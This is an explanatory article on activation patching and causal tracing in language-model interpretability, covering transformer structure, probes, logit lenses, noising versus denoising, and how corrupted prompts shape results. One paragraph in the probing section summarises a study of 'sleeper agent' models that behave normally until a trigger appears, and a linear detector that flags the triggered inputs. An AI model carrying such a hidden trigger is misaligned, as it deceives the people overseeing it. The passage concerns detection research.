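# Activation patching and causal tracing: locating where a language model uses its context

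## Language models, context, and the limits of reading activations

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a given output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces one internal state in one run with the corresponding state from the other, and checks whether the output changes. Causal tracing is a well-known version of the method, designed to find where a language model recalls facts. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations.

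Researchers apply these methods mostly to language models, often to learn how a model uses its context, the text it has been given. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and the right prediction may depend on one word many lines back. Some internal part has to detect that word, and other parts have to carry the information forward and use it. Identifying those parts has become a practical concern. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for the interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on "what contextual factors drove its decisions".

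Reading a model's states is easier than swapping them between runs, but it only shows what information is present. Patching exists to test which of that information the model uses.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins by looking up a vector of numbers for each token in the prompt. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer of the model adds its output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update from one layer to the next as

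$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what the layer's attention heads add there, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what its MLP layer adds (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, an old name for a simple neural network). Any such vector, computed at one position during one run, is an activation. The parts of the model that compute activations (attention heads, MLP layers, and the single neurons inside MLP layers) are called components.

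Because every step in the equation is an addition, the residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position. The equation leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component takes it as input. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves it out, because for a fixed input it does little more than reweight the terms of the sum.

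After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads and MLP layers differ in what they take as input. An MLP layer at position $i$ takes only the vector at position $i$. It expands that vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back, with the same weights at every position. A head at position $i$ takes the vectors at position $i$ and at all earlier positions. It computes a "query" from its own position and a "key" from each position it can reach, and the match between query and key sets an attention weight $A_{ij}$, with weights that add up to one over the source positions $j$. The head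 then adds this to the residual stream:

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j^{(l-1)}$$

The matrix $W_V$ selects what the head reads from the source position, and $W_O$ sets how it writes the result at the destination. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that this formula separates the choice of source positions, which $A determines$, from the choice of what information to move, which $W_O W_V$ determines.

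Without the attention term in the update equation, no position would receive information from any other. Elhage and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model with no layers, which can at best predict each token from the one just before it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding MLP layers would allow a more elaborate prediction, but still from that single token. All use of context therefore passes through attention heads at some point.

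### Picking up, moving, using

Consider a prompt that begins "Anna lives in London", continues for a few sentences about something else, and ends "Anna's home city is". For the model to answer "London" from the prompt, at least three things have to happen. First, components at the position of "London" have to represent the city in a form that later components can use, perhaps already tied to Anna. Second, an attention head at a later position has to attend to that position and copy the relevant information from it. Third, components at the final position, or the unembedding matrix itself, have to use the copied information to raise the logit of "London". Real models may take more steps, for instance by first collecting information from the opening sentence at its full stop.

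Any of the three can fail on its own. For example, a model can correctly represent Anna's city at the position of "London" and still answer "Paris" because no attention head retrieved that information.

Attention heads can't read from later tokens, so the model computes its state at "London" without access to the question that comes later. That state has to serve whatever question might follow, so it usually holds a good deal of information that the actual question doesn't require. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. They also note how crowded the stream gets, since an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have contributed to a state as it has dimensions. Someone who looks for "London" in such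 a state has a fair chance of finding it, whether or not the model ever uses it.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The researcher collects the residual stream at a chosen layer and position over many prompts, labels each activation with the property of interest (such as whether the city was London or Rome), and fits the classifier. In a linear probe, the prediction is $g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $g$ turns scores into class probabilities. If the probe does well on new prompts, the property is decodable from the activation, and comparing layers shows roughly where in the model it becomes decodable.

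A flexible enough probe can score well by computing the property itself from partial information, or by fitting noise. Barez and colleagues recommend a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. The same probe is trained on random labels, and its accuracy on those is subtracted from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones gives little evidence that the activations encode the property. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that a linear classifier misses.

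The bigger limitation is that a probe is trained and tested using only activations and labels, so the layers after the probed one have no effect on the result. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, therefore treats probing results as correlations between a representation and a property, which leave open whether the model's predictions depend on that property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features its probes relied on did not drive the model's behaviour.

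A correlation is enough for some jobs, such as detection. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The study's researchers built a linear detector from simple pairs of prompts, such as a question about doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. Showing that a sentence in the prompt caused the model's behavior requires a different kind of evidence.

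### Attention maps

An attention map plots the weights $A_{ij}$. If a head at the final position puts 90% of its weight on "London", the map shows where that head's input comes from, but not necessarily whether that input affects the model's output.

The attention map contains $A$ but leaves out $W_O W_V h_j$, the other part of the formula for a head's output. A head can therefore put nearly all its weight on "London" and copy almost nothing from it, or copy something no later component uses. By the middle of the model, earlier heads have also written into the position of "London" and may have copied the city elsewhere, so weight on that position is no longer weight on the word itself. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) makes the same point about image models and treats attention maps only as qualitative pictures.

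Researchers have argued for years about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that across a range of language tasks, attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of a word's importance. They also found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) reply that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are mistaken. They isolate the effective part of an attention matrix, which they call efficient attention, and show that it has a causal role in the output in tasks that require context. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because the raw attention matrix is not itself the explanation if its effective part must first be isolated.

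### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

The unembedding matrix normally acts only on the final residual stream. In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist applied it to the residual stream at earlier layers, a technique now known as the logit lens. It gives a ranked list of tokens at each layer, as if the model ended there. Barez and colleagues describe how, in a twelve-layer model given the sequence A B C A B, the correct next token, C, can enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rank first by the final layer.

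An intermediate state need not be in the format the unembedding matrix is trained to decode. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that for BLOOM, an open language model, the top token in more than half of the earlier layers is often the input token. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned transformation at each layer. But it is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to show that prediction instead of the intermediate steps.

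The newest variants include the Jacobian lens (2026), which measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer shifts the final residual stream at the same and later positions. It averages this effect over many prompts and uses the average as its translation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) improved it by fitting separate averages to clusters of activations and largely discarding the clusters that give poor readouts. These lenses are closer to a causal measure than a probe is, because they are based on how the model responds to changes. But an average over prompts describes what a kind of state tends to promote, and doesn't establish whether it did so on a particular prompt.

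Direct logit attribution applies the same projection to the output of a single component. The final residual stream is a sum, so the logit of a token $t$ is a sum as well:

$$\text{logit}(t) = w_t \cdot h^{(0)} + \sum_l w_t \cdot a^{(l)} + \sum_l w_t \cdot m^{(l)}$$

All the vectors belong to the last position, $w_t$ is the unembedding vector for $t$, and the final normalisation keeps the value it had in the run. Each attention term splits into one term per head. Researchers often compute the sum for the logit of "London" minus the logit of "Rome", to measure how much each component raised one answer's logit relative to the other's.

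Rai and colleagues class all these projections as correlational. This includes direct logit attribution, whose terms add up exactly to the logit in one run but cover only each component's direct effect on the output. When an MLP layer picks up "London" at that word's position, far back in the prompt, its output there gets a contribution of exactly zero because it isn't written at the last position. Without that output, though, the attention heads may have nothing to move. The sum also doesn't show how changing one term would have changed the others.

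### Present but unused

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a very small example of a probe that recovers a value the network doesn't use. The network takes three numbers and computes three hidden values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third alone. Its output copies the sum of all three and gives the other hidden values a weight of zero. For the input 3, 4, 5, the hidden values are 7, 12 and 5, and the output is 12. A probe recovers 3 + 4 from the network without error, but replacing the 7 with any other number leaves the output at 12, so the network does not get its answer by adding 3 and 4 first and then adding 5.

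The same thing can happen with Anna's city. Suppose the residual stream at the last position contains two relevant numbers, $u$ and $v$, which both start at zero. A head in layer 5 attends to the city in the prompt and sets $u$ to +1 for London and −1 for Rome. The unembedding matrix ignores $u$, and the logit of "London" minus the logit of "Rome" is $4v$. In model A, a head in layer 7 also attends to the city and sets $v$ to +1 for London and −1 for Rome, and no component reads $u$. In model B, the layer-7 head also attends to the city but writes nothing, and the layer-7 MLP copies $u$ into $v$. The two models compare as follows on the London prompt.

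| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the city after layer 5 | perfect | perfect |
| Attention in layers 5 and 7 | on the city | on the city |
| Logit lens after layer 5, London minus Rome | 0 | 0 |
| Logit lens after layer 7, London minus Rome | +4 | +4 |
| Direct logit attribution, layer-5 head | 0 | 0 |
| Direct logit attribution, layer 7 | +4, from the head | +4, from the MLP layer |
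| Output after setting $u$ to −1 | London | Rome |

The probe decodes "London" in both models, from a state that no later layer reads in model A but that the whole answer depends on in model B. The logit lens after layer 5 is blank for both, which would be misleading for B, and the attention maps match. Direct logit attribution shows that different components wrote $v$, but the layer-5 head scores zero in both models. If the residual stream held a second copy of the city, this method also could not show where B's MLP layer got it. Only the last row shows whether $u$ matters, and filling it in required changing $u$ and letting the model run on.

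## Activation patching, step by step

Setting $u$ to −1 was easy because the toy models kept the city in a single number with a known meaning. In a real model, the city is represented by some part of a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which vector would stand for "Rome". Activation patching therefore takes the replacement from the model itself. The researcher runs the model on a prompt that names Rome and copies the vector the component computes there.

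### The three runs

The method needs a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt, which differ in the information under study and lead to different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations of all the components of interest.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
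3. **Patched run.** Run the model on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored clean one, let the model compute everything after that as usual, and record the output.

The researcher compares the third output with the other two, then repeats the third run for the next component. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that many of these studies use, has 144 attention heads. Testing them all takes 146 runs for each pair of prompts.

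Recomputing the later activations in the third run makes this a causal test. Suppose the patch replaces the output of the layer 10 MLP at position 5. Layers 1 to 9 stay as they were, and so does everything at positions 1 to 4, because attention heads can't read from later positions. At position 5, the residual stream after layer 10 is the old sum with one term replaced. From layer 11 on, components that read from position 5 get a different input and may compute a different output, and the change can spread to later positions. The patch therefore measures the component's effect along every path to the output, including the indirect paths that direct logit attribution leaves out.

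Patching the residual stream at one layer and position is coarser, since it replaces everything the earlier layers wrote there. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with such coarse patches and then moving to single heads, MLP layers or neurons. The prompts need to line up token by token, or position 5 will hold different parts of the sentence in the two runs. Names need some care because one name can span several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four.

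*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without a research background run such patches by dragging one state onto another. In its example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The user then drags the state at "Tower" after layer 20 from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, and the model answers "Paris". The logit lens ranks "France" first for that state and "Paris" only third.

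### A false capital

In this example, the clean prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The corrupted prompt replaces "London" with "Madrid". The measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "London" minus the logit of "Madrid". The component to patch is the residual stream at the last position after layer 15 of a 30-layer model. All the numbers are invented.

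| Run | City in the prompt | State at the last position after layer 15 | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | London | from the London prompt | 4 |
| Corrupted | Madrid | from the Madrid prompt | −4 |
| Patched | Madrid | from the London prompt | 2 |

Write $Y(p)$ for the logit difference on prompt $p$, and $Y(p, M(q))$ for the logit difference on prompt $p$ when component $M$ has the activation it computes on prompt $q$. The total effect is the change in output that comes from changing the whole prompt:

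$$\text{TE} = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted}) = 4 - (-4) = 8$$

The indirect effect is the change that comes from leaving the prompt corrupted and changing only the component:

$$\text{IE} = Y(\text{corrupted}, M(\text{clean})) - Y(\text{corrupted}) = 2 - (-4) = 6$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the normalised score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 0.75$$

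A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. A score below 0 means that the patch pushed the model further towards "Madrid". Dividing by the total effect makes prompts comparable even when the model is more confident on some than on others, but it also magnifies small incidental differences when the total effect is close to zero. Researchers therefore use pairs on which the output clearly changes.

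In the example, most of the information that decides between London and Madrid has reached the last position by layer 15. A likely reason for the missing quarter is that attention heads in layers 16 to 30 still read from earlier positions, where the prompt names Madrid.

Patching scores need not sum to 1, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that the other components split the remaining 0.25. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the position of the city, so patching the residual stream there turns the corrupted run into the clean run and scores exactly 1. Patching the last position after the last layer also scores exactly 1, because the logits depend only on the residual stream there. The same information passes through both places and counts fully toward both scores.

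### What the pair leaves out

The two prompts share the country, the question, the format and the fact that a city should come next. Components that process only these shared features compute the same activation in both runs, so patching them has no effect. The activations for the words "The capital of Poland is" are always identical because these words come before the city. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that only establish that the answer is a country.

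For the same reason, the London/Madrid pair can't be used to find where the model recalls "Warsaw", the answer it learned in training. A component that recalls Warsaw from "Poland" gets the same country in both prompts, and the measure doesn't include the logit of "Warsaw". Suppose the logits for Warsaw, London and Madrid are 10, 6 and 2 in the clean run; 10, 2 and 6 in the corrupted run; and 10, 5 and 3 in the patched run. The logit differences are again 4, −4 and 2, and the score is again 0.75, but the model answers "Warsaw" every time. The patch shows where the model handles the city named in the prompt, even though the model doesn't give that city as its answer. Studying how the learned answer competes with the one in the prompt would require another measure, and probably another pair of prompts.

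### Who gets the book

Many patching studies use a second task, where no memorised fact competes with the prompt. The model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task as indirect object identification (IOI). Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the book, and John is the subject. One can solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice, and giving the one that remains.

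Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random places, objects and single-token names. Their main measure was the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its average probability for the indirect object was only 49%, because other continuations, such as "the", are also possible.

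To make a corrupted prompt, Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary". The sentence then reads "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to", and the answer becomes "John". Only the giver has changed. Wang and colleagues instead use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the office, Carol gave a book to", which leaves no single right answer. The choice of corrupted prompt can affect the results.

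### Denoising and noising

All the patches so far put a clean activation into the corrupted run, which is called denoising. The opposite procedure, noising, puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. In the Poland example, noising would replace the London prompt's state at the last position after layer 15 with the corresponding state from the Madrid prompt. If the logit difference fell from 4 to −1 (again an invented number), the noising effect would be 5, or 0.625 of the total effect.

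Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. These questions can have opposite answers. Let components A and B each have the value 1 if they carry the clean information and 0 if they don't, and let the output be 1 if the model gives the clean answer. Suppose first that A and B are redundant, so that either one is enough (A OR B):

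| Run | A | B | Output | Result of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 1 | restores the answer |
| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 1 | restores the answer |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 1 | no effect |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 1 | no effect |

Denoising finds both components and noising finds neither, since each covers for the other. Now suppose that the model needs both (A AND B):

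| Run | A | B | Output | Result of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | no effect |
| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 0 | no effect |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | breaks the answer |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 0 | breaks the answer |

This time noising finds both components and denoising finds neither. A researcher who ran only one procedure could conclude that neither component matters, even though the model's answer depends entirely on them. Lincroft and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that if a denoising patch leaves the output unchanged, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". In the AND case, component A carries relevant information but can't restore the answer while B is still corrupted.

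"Sufficient" can also mislead, because denoising one component may restore the output even when other parts of the circuit are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising only the head doesn't restore "Prize", because the second word is still random, but denoising only the neuron does.

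Like the head, the neuron depends on other components. Its stored activation comes from the clean run, where the head had already copied "Nobel" and the second word was "Peace". A denoising patch therefore brings in the results of all the earlier clean computation that fed into the patched component. A successful patch shows that the information passes through that point, but the components that produced the information may have no effect when denoised individually.

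How much the results of noising and denoising differ depends a lot on the prompts. In the London/Madrid pair, either prompt could be labeled clean, and swapping the labels turns a noising run into a denoising run without changing the computation. A dataset that contained every such pair in both orders would therefore give the same average effect for both procedures. This symmetry doesn't hold when the corrupted prompt has no answer of its own, like the one about Alice, Bob and Carol.

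Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how well noising and denoising agree on which attention heads matter most. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names and 0.51 when they used three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it fell as low as 0.15, or almost no agreement. They attribute most of this to how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are, and prove that the difference between a component's noising and denoising effects is an interaction between that component and the rest of the model.

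Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that most current work uses noising by default. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models trained to score other models' answers), also defaults to noising. Reward models are trained on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, so the preferred answer serves as the clean input and the rejected one as the corrupted input. The library's guidance is to use noising to find components that must stay intact, and denoising to find those that can reverse the preference on their own.

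### From aspirin to attention heads

The terms "total effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug company might want to know how much of the recovery is due to the drug itself and how much to the aspirin.

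The direct effect is easier to define. It is the drug's effect when each patient's aspirin is held at the amount they would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect can't be isolated by holding a variable fixed, because no variable lies between the drug and the disease on the direct route. Pearl instead defined it by withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated. A denoising patch is the same operation, with the prompt as the drug and the activation as the aspirin.

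The experiment is usually impossible with real patients. A doctor can find out how much aspirin an untreated person would take under treatment only by treating them, and then they are no longer untreated. Researchers can run a language model on both prompts as often as they like, so they can directly measure effects that epidemiologists have to estimate under assumptions.

Pearl also showed that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect unless the system is linear. In the Poland example, the direct effect is 3, the change from the corrupted run (−4) to a run on the London prompt with the component held at its Madrid value (−1). Adding the denoising effect of 6 gives 9, one more than the total effect. Adding the noising effect of 5 instead gives exactly the total effect, 8. The direct and noising effects add up to the total effect in every model, because the intermediate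 run cancels out of the sum.

He describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug cures this patient, yet its direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, and the case matches the earlier AND table.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the framework to language models in a study of gender bias. Their first task used prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". For this prompt, GPT-2 assigned 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt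 but set the neuron's activation to the value it had for "man".

For attention heads they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation shows whom the model takes "she" to be. They swapped "she" for "he" and patched each head's attention weights, though patching a head's output is now more common. A few heads in the middle layers had the largest effects. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 well-chosen heads had as much effect as patching all 144. Many of the other 134 also mattered, but they reduced the effect, so a good selection leaves them out.

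In GPT-2 small, patching all neurons together at the position of the profession had an effect of 112.3, while the effects of patching them separately summed to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another. Some of the gap may come from the measure, however, because adding to the logit difference multiplies the ratio of probabilities. Neurons that each shifted the logit difference slightly and independently would therefore also have a joint effect far larger than the sum of their separate effects. A 113-fold change in the ratio corresponds to a shift of about 4.7 in the logit difference, which is not far from 4.0.

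### Predicting the result of a swap

Atticus Geiger and colleagues reached the same operation through a different line of research. They called it an interchange intervention in 2020, and a year later, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, they used it to test hypotheses about the algorithm a network carries out. Suppose again that a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it stores the sum of the first two in a certain place. The researcher runs it on 1, 2, 3 and replaces the activation in that place with the one from 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 15 would also be a large effect, but it would suggest that the place already held the sum of all three.

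Vig and colleagues measured how much the output changed. Geiger and colleagues used a much stricter test, which required that for every pair of inputs, the output change to the exact value the hypothesis predicts.

They applied it to a version of the language model BERT that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The sentences combined words like "every", "no" and "not every" in complicated ways, and the model was right 88% of the time. One hypothesis was that the model works out how the objects of the two sentences are related (such as "bread" and "stale bread") and uses this relation for its answer. They tested swaps on all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. Probes could decode the relation at nearly every place they examined, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few, most consistently at one position in the fourth layer.

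Even there the match was partial. Geiger and colleagues searched for the largest group of examples within which every swap came out as predicted, and their explanation covers only that group. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later work on the theory, extends the operation to swaps in which the inserted activation itself comes from a patched run, and to swaps of a variable that is spread over several components.

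### One operation, many names

Several groups developed activation patching separately, so it has several names. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, though most of these terms are also used in a narrower sense.

| Name | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | Patching with an activation from another input, often to test a stated hypothesis |
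| Causal mediation analysis | The statistical framework that defines direct and indirect effects; sometimes patching itself |
| Causal tracing | Denoising after adding random noise to the subject of the prompt; sometimes any denoising |
| Resample ablation | Noising |
| Zero or mean ablation | Replacing an activation with zeros or with an average |
| Path patching | Patching a component's activation only along chosen routes to later components |

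The term "causal tracing" causes the most trouble, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using it. Path patching is an extension of the method, not just another name for it. Wang and colleagues introduced it as a generalisation of the approach of Vig and colleagues.

The run that supplies the activation is usually called the "source", and the run that receives it may be called the "destination", "target" or "base". The source run uses the clean prompt in denoising and the corrupted prompt in noising.

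Even the formally defined term "natural indirect effect" has two definitions. Pearl, and later Vig and colleagues, keep the original input and change only the mediator, as in denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention, in which that quantity is the "pure indirect effect" and "natural indirect effect" refers to noising. Two papers can therefore correctly report different natural indirect effects for the same head.

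## How the corrupted prompt and the measure change the answer

Before running a patch, a researcher has to choose a corrupted prompt and a measure of the output. Both choices affect which components look important, sometimes enough to change a paper's conclusion. Patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the clean and corrupted runs, so the choice of corrupted prompt limits which components a researcher can find.

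### Three corruptions of one question

Take the clean prompt "Anna lives in London. Ben lives in Rome. Q: Where does Anna live? A:", which the model completes with "London". Here are three ways to corrupt it:

| Corruption | Corrupted prompt | Answer | What a patch can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the fact | Anna lives in Madrid. Ben lives in Rome. Q: Where does Anna live? A: | Madrid | Components that carry Anna's city from the passage to the answer |
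| Swap the person asked about | Anna lives in London. Ben lives in Rome. Q: Where does Ben live? A: | Rome | Components that register who the question is about and select a city accordingly |
| Delete the passage | Q: Where does Anna live? A: | None in the prompt | Anything that depends on there being a passage |

With the first corruption, a component that only represents that the question is about Anna scores zero. With the second, every position in the passage scores zero, because the passage comes before the question. The heads that copy the city to the last position should show up with both corruptions. A component that shows up only with the second is a candidate for the selection step.

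Deleting the passage makes the runs differ in the city, in whether there is anything to copy, and in the position of every word of the question, so a large effect could come from any of these. The logit difference also has no natural second answer, and the tokens no longer line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models handle damaged inputs, had the same alignment problem and restricted its patching to replaced and misspelled words, which keep the prompt the same length. An unrelated passage of equal length would solve the alignment problem here too, but not the other problems.

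In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) write that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". They corrupted multiple-choice prompts in two ways, moving either the letter of the right answer or its content to a different option. They then patched the residual stream at the line breaks after the affected options, matching options by letter. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the patch restored 94% of the clean answer's lost logit when the letter had moved, but only 18% when the content had. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 72% and 91%.

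Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) make the same argument in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection appears unnecessary when its signal is replaced with the signal from another input, because nothing changes, but replacing the signal with zeros breaks the model. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task, which no experiment can settle.

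The result also depends on which words in the sentence are corrupted. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 small on the IOI sentence about John, Mary and the book, which names John twice. Three attention heads are known to copy the right name to the output. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of them. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three in five of six combinations of corruption and measure, but missed the earlier heads found by corrupting the second "John". Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend corrupting different words in turn.

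In a usable pair, the corrupted prompt must also change the answer. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) can generate corrupted prompts automatically, for instance by swapping a named entity or adding a distracting sentence. It warns users who try to locate components with a pair that keeps the same answer. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors in balancing parentheses, kept a corrupted prompt only if the model, when given that prompt, assigned a lower logit to the clean answer than to the corrupted one.

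Some behaviours may have no good pair of prompts. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that each new task needs its own hand-made rule for what to change, which is partly a matter of judgement. Using random noise appears to avoid the need for such a rule.

### Noise or another word

Meng and colleagues used noise in their original causal tracing experiment. They kept the prompt and disturbed the embeddings of the subject, which are the vectors the model looks up for the subject's tokens:

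$$\tilde{e} = e + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, (3\sigma)^2 I)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of a subject token, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a normal distribution. The noise has nine times the variance of the embeddings, so the original word accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the result. Adding noise works for any prompt and never changes its length. But the noisy vectors don't correspond to any word, and nothing like them appeared in training, so the activations that follow may be off-distribution, meaning unlike any that ordinary text produces.

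Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the kind of noise. Uniform noise produced smaller effects that were still large enough to trace, and noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings also worked. They didn't compare adding noise with swapping in a different real word in this check.

Zhang and Nanda compared ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the effect, in what they describe as the first systematic study of such choices. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49%. They corrupted the subject either by adding noise or by swapping in the other subject from the pair, and then restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring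 layers at a time.

With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the original finding that MLP layers in the early middle of the model matter most for recalling facts. The peak was barely visible with token replacement, and across window sizes it was two to five times higher with noise.

The difference doesn't always go in that direction. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Scaling down the results from noise therefore can't correct them, because nobody knows the direction of the error in advance.

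The two methods also picked out different attention heads. On 500 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they used probability as the measure, each method detected six of the 13 heads they were looking for in the published circuit, but not the same six. Noise also made another head appear harmful, although earlier work had found that this head helps with the task.

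They attribute this to noise disturbing the model's normal workings as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When "Mary" replaces the second "John", the pattern stays the same but with the two names swapped. Under noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

The split isn't strong evidence of damage, because we would also expect one if the noise had only erased which name occurs twice. A second test gives stronger evidence. Under token replacement, restoring the earlier heads that steer the name-copying heads brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. Under noise, restoring the same heads brought it to only 0.49, so something else was still wrong in the noisy run.

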